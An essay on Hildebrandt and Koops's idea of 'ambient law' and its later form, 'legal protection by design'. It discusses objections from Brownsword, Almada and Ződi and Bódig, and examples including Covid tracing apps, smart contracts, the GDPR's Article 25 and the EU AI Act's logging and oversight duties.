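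Hildebrandt and Koops partly answered Brownsword with the example of a car that detects when its driver is tired. The car could warn her and let her decide whether to drive, or it could prevent her from starting it. The warning works like a regulative rule, which people can break and which guides behaviour that is possible without the rule, such as driving fast. Preventing her from starting the car works like a constitutive rule, which determines whether an act can exist, as the rules of chess determine what counts as checkmate. Engineers can choose the warning, so a norm built into technology does not have to rule out disobedience.

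Written law has constitutive rules of its own. A couple who hold a wedding party without the legal formalities are not married, but they have not disobeyed the law of marriage. If constitutive rules were always an affront to moral freedom, much of ordinary private law would be too.

The comparison with marriage is imperfect, because an unmarried couple can still live together and a court may later grant them some of the rights of spouses, whereas a tired driver whose car refuses to drive cannot make her journey at all. A car that only warns her avoids this problem, but a legislature will be most tempted to require refusal where one driver who ignores a warning could kill someone.

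Brownsword's objection is also weaker against protection from profiling than against cars that control their drivers, because most of the norms in Hildebrandt and Koops's plan would restrict companies and public bodies. Few people would think a shop's moral development suffers when it loses the chance to do wrong by applying a hidden profile. The objection applies more strongly when the technology restricts the people it protects, for example by stopping a customer from giving away data that she wants to share.

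Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues also wanted softcoding to preserve disobedience. In their example, a good Samaritan could switch her car to a different set of machine-readable rules that lets her pass a red light, or write such a set herself and share it with others. But the murderous driver in Yeung's example could download the same rules. And when a rule protects personal data, the company usually has the most interest in switching it off. An override is easier to defend if the car records it and the driver has to justify it afterwards, much as drivers can speed past a camera but must answer for it later. The good Samaritan could then argue in court that the emergency excused her.

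Even a norm that leaves room for disobedience must come from someone with the authority to make it. Hildebrandt and Koops assigned that role to a democratic legislature, but legislatures usually enact general duties and leave the details to others. *EU By-Design Regulation in the Algorithmic Society* describes how the law obliges businesses to build certain values into their products, and developers have to turn that obligation into engineering specifications. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (2023) that such duties in effect hand rule-making to unelected software designers, who decide what the norm means in practice.

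Designers can make very different decisions and still say in good faith that they have complied. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, compared calling for "privacy by design" without defining privacy to calling for "democracy by design" without specifying what kind of democracy. A designer who understands privacy as secrecy might encrypt the would-be vegetarian's shopping list and consider the work finished. One who shares Hildebrandt's view, that privacy protects people as they work out who they are, would also have to show her the profile that the shop applies to her.

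A legislature could reduce this discretion by writing detailed specifications, but it would have to amend the statute whenever the technology changed. It could also leave the details to designers and rely on courts to correct mistakes, but courts can do that only if somebody notices a problem and sues. Almada's argument is therefore a serious one for ambient law. A statute can require legal protection to be built into technology without any elected body having considered the rule the technology applies.

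### Who has a reason to build it?

Hildebrandt and Koops did not expect the market to supply ambient law, because companies have more reason to build copyright protection into technology than to build in legal protection for the people they profile. Film and music companies lose sales when people copy their products, so they have good reason to pay for software that prevents copying. Companies that profit from personal data have the opposite incentive with privacy-enhancing technologies, which reduce the supply of the data they sell or use. Customers could in theory pay for privacy themselves, but people who do not know they are being profiled are unlikely to look for protection.

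Protecting data can have drawbacks for a manufacturer, as the toy robot example shows. If the company keeps the children's pictures, it can use them to improve its own face recognition and stop depending on an outside supplier. Strict data minimisation would remove that opportunity. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues also pointed out that if a device sends back no diagnostic data, its maker has less information for improving the product or fixing faults early. They added that storing settings on the device instead of on a website costs more and is less convenient.

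A legal duty could change these incentives, but it has to be clear enough for engineers to follow. Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, studied the GDPR's duty of data protection by design in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), before the duty took effect. He predicted that its flaws, including a lack of clear guidance and incentives for engineers, would probably limit its influence on how companies develop information systems.

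Since the market would not provide the technology, Hildebrandt and Koops looked for political pressure and turned to two theorists of participatory democracy. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1920s that a public forms when people suffer the consequences of dealings they took no part in, and organise to control them. This describes people whom companies classify using other people's data. But Dewey saw that people who cannot trace the consequences to their source struggle to form a public. TETs would help by showing people that others are in the same position.

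The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thought that democratic politics could not remove deep disagreements, and that its institutions should let opponents fight them out as legitimate adversaries. If she is right, a committee of experts cannot settle how much information an intelligent environment may hold about its inhabitants by finding the best technical compromise, because people who lose the argument must be able to reopen it. Herbert Burkert, a German legal scholar, had similarly written in 1997 that the people PETs are meant to serve should take part in designing them.

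Participation takes time and attention, and a company can release several versions of a product while citizens are still learning what the first one does. Neither Dewey nor Mouffe explained how to get a technical standard changed. The Covid-19 tracing apps of 2020 are an unusually good test, because governments, companies, researchers and the public all took an interest in the same privacy technology at once.

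The apps were supposed to warn people who had been close to someone infected. Each phone sent out random, changing codes by Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. In a centralised system, an infected person's phone uploaded its record of contacts to a server run by or for the health authorities, which worked out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the phone uploaded only information about its own codes. Other phones downloaded this and checked it against the codes they had stored, so the authorities never received a list of who had met whom.

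Academic researchers developed a decentralised system called DP-3T. In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a similar system that health authorities could use in their apps. Centralised apps could not use it, and Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth made them unreliable on iPhones when they were not open on the screen. France asked Apple to lift the restrictions, without success, and launched a centralised app anyway. Britain tried one on the Isle of Wight, where it detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones, and abandoned it in June. Germany had already switched to the decentralised model in April.

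The apps count against the prediction that the market would not supply PETs. Within weeks, two of the world's largest companies provided one free to hundreds of millions of people. But the case was not typical, because neither company planned to earn money from the contact data and both had an interest in showing that people could trust their phones. The design also drew heavily on university research. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues were not surprised that such work began in universities, because it needs slow collaboration between lawyers and engineers, which commercial competition discourages.

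There was some public participation of the kind Dewey had in mind. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in April warning that centralised systems could become tools of surveillance, and the German government changed course a week later. But critics and protesters did not have to persuade every government, because the companies' decision made the centralised option unattractive almost everywhere. In *Privacy engineering and the techno-regulatory imaginary*, a study of the profession that emerged to put the GDPR's design requirements into practice, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2022) discuss how Apple and Google shaped the outcome.

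Many privacy advocates welcomed the rules that Apple and Google built into their phones, and a central record of people's contacts would have been dangerous in the wrong hands. By Hildebrandt and Koops's standards, though, the rules were good privacy technology but not ambient law, because no parliament had voted on them. France's National Assembly, by contrast, had debated the centralised app and voted for it. A statute might have required Apple to open its Bluetooth functions to health authorities, but no government passed one in time.

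## How did ambient law lead to legal protection by design?

In the same year as the article with Koops, Hildebrandt (2010) gave ambient law a new name in *Juridische bescherming 'by design'?* ("Legal protection 'by design'?"), an editorial in a Dutch journal of legal philosophy. Hildebrandt argued that a democracy should not leave the design of new infrastructure to the market and technical experts if it has large implications for existing legal safeguards.

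One of her examples was a carpet with wireless chips that register a patient's movements, so that the house can call the doctor if they suggest a fall. The patient can live at home for longer, but the house also continuously stores data that can reveal much else about her. The 1995 directive gave the patient a right to know the logic behind this processing. Hildebrandt pointed out that even if the company were willing to explain it, nobody had the technical means to check whether the explanation was true.

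Hildebrandt did not think a legislature could solve the problem by handing legal norms over to privacy-enhancing and transparency-enhancing technologies. Translating the norms into code would remove some of the ambiguity that lets the meaning of law develop. It might also produce rules that nobody could break, which seemed to her closer to discipline or administration than to law. She argued that protection counted as "legal" only if it was democratically enacted and contestable, the two conditions of ambient law. She cited her article with Koops for both conditions and warned that contestability would be hard to build into technology.

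### Three objections

The following year Hildebrandt used both names in an article subtitled *Objections and Refutations*. She discussed three possible objections:

- Law should be technology-neutral, so legal protection cannot be part of a technical design.
- Ambient law is a form of command and control, in which the legislature dictates from above instead of working with companies.
- Ambient law is just techno-regulation, the use of technology to enforce administrative rules.

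Her general reply was that all three misunderstand the idea, because law as we know it is already embodied in the technology of writing and print.

This reply works best against the demand for neutrality, because if print has shaped the law, keeping a norm on paper is also a technological choice. It is weaker against the charge of command and control, since printing statutes does not settle how closely a legislature should direct engineers. Hildebrandt's editorial answers that charge better. She did not expect politicians to retrain as computer scientists, but she wanted them to study how a norm changes when it is translated into technology and to take responsibility for the result. Companies could still do much of the work.

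Hildebrandt took up techno-regulation again in a debate with Ronald Leenes, who later wrote with Koops about the limits of hard-coding. In *Technologische en juridische normativiteit*, Hildebrandt (2011) largely agreed with him that techno-regulation threatens to merge the legislature's task of making rules with the executive's task of administering them. But she rejected the view of law as a tool for modifying behaviour, because it treats people as objects of regulation. A speed limiter in a car modifies behaviour without addressing the driver, whereas a traffic law addresses her as someone who can obey, refuse, or argue that the limit did not apply on that road. Hildebrandt also wanted lawyers to examine technology that affects people's rights by accident, such as a social network whose default settings expose more about its users than they realise.

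### Why neutral law may need specific rules

Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, distinguished three objectives of technology-neutral law. The innovation objective is to avoid rules that favour or hold back a particular technology. The sustainability objective is to write rules abstract enough not to go out of date quickly. The compensation objective is to restore the substance of a human right when a particular technology threatens it. They argued that compensation sometimes requires a technology-specific rule, so a legislature may have to write one to keep the law as a whole neutral.

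One of their test cases was the EU's "cookie" directive of 2009, which requires websites to get consent before storing information on a user's device or reading what is already there, unless this is necessary for the service. Before such devices, a shop could not leave a marker in a customer's home and check it the next day. Website owners could not tell from a general right to privacy how to handle this new ability, so the directive added a specific rule. The rule covers more than cookies, which makes it more durable. But the familiar consent banners suggest that a specific rule can address the right problem and still protect people poorly.

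In chapter 10 of *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015, with extracts on her COHUBICOL project page *Legal Protection by Design*), Hildebrandt argued that compensation should ensure that the arrival of a new information infrastructure does not by itself weaken legal protection. She called this approach "prudent" because it starts from existing rights, but not "prudish", because it accepts that technology may change what people value. Any change in the scope of a legal norm should involve the people it affects.

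This test needs a baseline, and the past contains more than one. A customer in a large city in 1990 could shop almost anonymously, while a village grocer may have known that a customer was turning vegetarian before her family did. But the grocer could not have predicted it from the habits of a hundred thousand other customers. To decide how much privacy people have lost to profiling, a legislature has to choose which of these differences matter, and that choice is partly a decision about new rights.

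The book's title refers to a paradox Hildebrandt saw in legal protection by design. She argued that without it, law would turn into administration or techno-regulation, but that building it into computer systems would also end the dominance of written law. Because engineers could not simply copy the qualities of print into software, she thought they would have to find or create features of the new systems that are compatible with a legal norm, then test whether these serve justice, legal certainty and the norm's purpose. For instance, a printed benefits decision gives its recipient time to object before anyone collects a debt, but software collects at once unless somebody programs a waiting period and a way to stop the payment.

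### Why "legal by design" is an oxymoron

By then other lawyers were using a similar phrase for something Hildebrandt opposed. In 2015 Paul Lippe, Daniel Martin Katz and Dan Jackson proposed "legal by design" to handle the complexity of banking regulation. Hildebrandt uses the term for systems that translate legal norms into code so that compliance becomes wholly or partly automatic. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement by themselves, are one example.

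Hildebrandt objects that systems such as smart contracts merge legislation, execution and adjudication, which the rule of law keeps apart. Suppose a smart contract locks a tenant out of her flat when the rent is a day late. She may have withheld the rent because the landlord would not repair the heating, and in many countries the law would at least let her argue that she was entitled to. But the program has already interpreted the contract, found a breach and carried out the penalty.

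Hildebrandt gives two reasons for calling "legal by design" an oxymoron. The first, which Brownsword shares, is that law assumes people are able to disobey it. The formalities of marriage count against this reason, because nobody can disobey them. The second is that somebody has to interpret legal norms to apply them, and anyone affected can dispute the interpretation. This is the better argument because it also covers the rules of marriage. A couple told that their wedding was invalid can argue that they did complete the formalities.

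A tenant evicted through a smart contract can still sue, but only after losing access to the flat, and the landlord no longer needs to persuade a court before evicting her. Hildebrandt's argument is a strong objection to automating a penalty that someone may have good reason to dispute, but a much weaker one to software that fills in a bank's routine reports.

In *Saved by Design*, Hildebrandt (2017) wrote that legal protection by design is meant to preserve fundamental rights where computer systems are changing what legal protection amounts to in practice, rather than to enforce compliance. Developers would have to make their systems' predictions testable and contestable, and offer more than one way of modelling the world. She also warned that good design makes protection possible but does not guarantee it, because protection also depends on other things, including liability for companies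 that do not invest in it.

### What changed after 2010

Hildebrandt's project page lists her 2010 article with Koops among the sources of legal protection by design, which has much in common with ambient law.

| | Ambient law in 2010 | Legal protection by design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target technology | Ambient Intelligence and profiling | Data-driven infrastructure in general, blockchain, and software that lawyers and courts use |
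| Democratic enactment | Required | Required, with legal duties on those who build the systems |
| Contestability | Required, in the last resort before a court | Required, and developers must design for it |
| Insight into the system | TETs show people the profiles that others may apply to them | Others can test the system, so that people can contest its output |
| Written law | Ambient law supplements it | It remains necessary but loses its dominance |

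Moving from transparency to testability addresses the complaint in Hildebrandt's editorial that nobody could check a company's explanation. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that her postcode did not affect the decision. An auditor with access to the system could check this claim by submitting a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and comparing the results. Testing can also reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect.

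But testing is work for specialists. In 2010 Hildebrandt and Koops wanted the would-be vegetarian to learn, in the shop, that a seller had guessed her intention. An auditor's report on the seller's software might come out a year later and would not mention her. The 2017 note and the project page include neither the personal device that was supposed to warn her nor "smart opacity", the selective hiding that its warnings would have allowed. These were the most original parts of the plan for protecting individuals and the hardest to build.

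The most important addition was the software that lawyers themselves use. From 2019 Hildebrandt led COHUBICOL, a European project in which lawyers and computer scientists studied programs that search case law, predict judgments or apply rules automatically. They built the Typology of Legal Technologies, an online tool for checking vendors' claims about such programs. In the Radboud University interview *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, she said that relying on systems trained on past decisions risked "fossilising the law". Vendors often cite trade secrets to refuse to let anyone examine their products, while their terms of service leave the buyer with the risk.

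As a possible remedy, her project proposal suggested that software that predicts judgments could run several algorithms on the same past cases and show where their predictions differ. A judge who saw one program give a tenant a 70 per cent chance of winning might take this as a fact about the case. If a second program trained on the same judgments gave the tenant 40 per cent, the judge would have a reason to go back to the arguments. But if all the programs had learned the same bias from the old judgments, their agreement would make the biased predictions look more trustworthy.

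### Data protection by design and the AI Act

Hildebrandt cites Article 25 of the GDPR as an example of legal protection by design. Since May 2018 it has required organisations that decide how to process personal data to build data protection principles into their systems, when they plan the processing and while they carry it out. By default, they may process only the data necessary for each purpose. They may take account of cost, risk and the state of the art.

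Article 25 meets both of the 2010 conditions, at least formally, because elected legislators adopted it and courts can review how an organisation applies it. It covers much less than ambient law because, like the 1995 directive, it applies only to personal data and gives people no access to group profiles built from other people's data. It also binds the organisation that uses a system, not the manufacturer. The GDPR's preamble only encourages manufacturers to consider data protection, and a small shop that buys standard software may have little influence over its design.

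The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed. Hildebrandt pointed to its rules on logging, human oversight and robustness while the Act was still a draft. In the final text they apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, employment and credit assessment:

- **Logging.** Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically. Article 19, which was Article 20 in the draft, requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on organisations that use the system. Both must normally keep them for at least six months.
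- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Article 14(3)(a) covers measures that the provider builds in where this is technically feasible. The people in charge must be able to disregard the system's output or stop it.
- **Robustness.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

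Once they apply, these rules would help a pupil like Zoe in some ways. Software that evaluates pupils and adjusts their lessons accordingly is likely to count as high-risk, so it would have to keep logs, and a teacher would have to be able to overrule it. But Article 12 does not entitle Zoe to see the logs, which mainly help providers, schools and authorities to monitor the system. The rules would probably not help the would-be vegetarian, because software that chooses food advertisements is not normally high-risk. Accuracy would not help her either, since her problem is that the seller guessed correctly.

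Moraes (2026) takes a more favourable view in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, calling the AI Act an expression of legal protection by design. Moraes, who works at Hildebrandt's university in Brussels, compares it with "ethics by design", in which developers voluntarily build ethical values into their products. When values such as privacy and fairness conflict, nobody has the authority to settle the matter on ethical grounds, and a company that ignores its own principles rarely faces consequences. Under the law, courts and regulators can make a binding decision.

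Moraes illustrates this with an imaginary system for deciding who qualifies for social benefits, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used software that treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of possible fraud, and had wrongly reclaimed benefits from tens of thousands of families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Under ethics by design, an internal review board might have noticed the problem, but the families could not have forced it to act. Under the AI Act, they could complain to an authority and demand an explanation, and the logs would provide evidence. Moraes adds that logs and oversight do not settle a dispute by themselves.

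The comparison is convincing about ethics, but Moraes applies Hildebrandt's concept too broadly. Many of the measures Moraes counts as legal protection by design, such as impact assessments and conformity assessments, are procedures that people carry out on paper. These may be valuable and may lead to better design, but a benefits office can complete an impact assessment without changing its software. In some cases the provider assesses its own conformity with the Act. If all of this is legal protection by design, the term covers most of modern product regulation and no longer distinguishes protection built into the technology.

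### Is code replacing law?

Laurence Diver, a former postdoctoral researcher on Hildebrandt's project, developed her idea into a theory of when code is legitimate, which he called "digisprudence". He distinguished legitimacy that comes from how people make the code from legitimacy that comes from its effects. He discussed legal protection by design under the first and Koops's criteria for normative technology under the second. This reflects a difference between Hildebrandt and Koops, since a regulator can apply many of Koops's criteria to a finished product, while Hildebrandt's conditions have to shape the product from the start. Diver had earlier argued that code turns law into one more user of technology. For example, a court can't get a log that the developer never programmed the software to keep, much as a customer can't use a feature that the developer left out.

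The legal theorists Ződi and Bódig doubt that the change is so drastic. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law* (2025), they criticise Hildebrandt, Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". They agree that technology is changing law, but think these writers compare code with too narrow a picture of law, taken from fields such as contract and criminal law, where courts settle disputes after the event. Modern states also issue huge numbers of technical rules, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, and code seems less foreign to law when compared with these rules, which tell people in advance what to do and leave less room for argument.

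Ződi and Bódig also dispute Hildebrandt's idea of "technological normativity", that a device can have normative effects nobody intended. One of Brownsword's examples is a golf cart whose satellite navigation keeps it on a set path. The player has no choice, so no norm guides her. But people designed the cart and others decided where it may go, and the law can hold them responsible. Ződi and Bódig argue that this kind of technology moves legal guidance from the player to the designers and managers.

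They deliberately leave legal protection by design aside, but their argument supports Hildebrandt's practical proposal, because duties on developers are what one would expect if legal guidance moves to the people who control the technology. Their argument also makes the proposal look less revolutionary. If law has regulated designers for generations, the AI Act continues an old practice, and Hildebrandt's claim that written law is losing its dominance becomes harder to defend.
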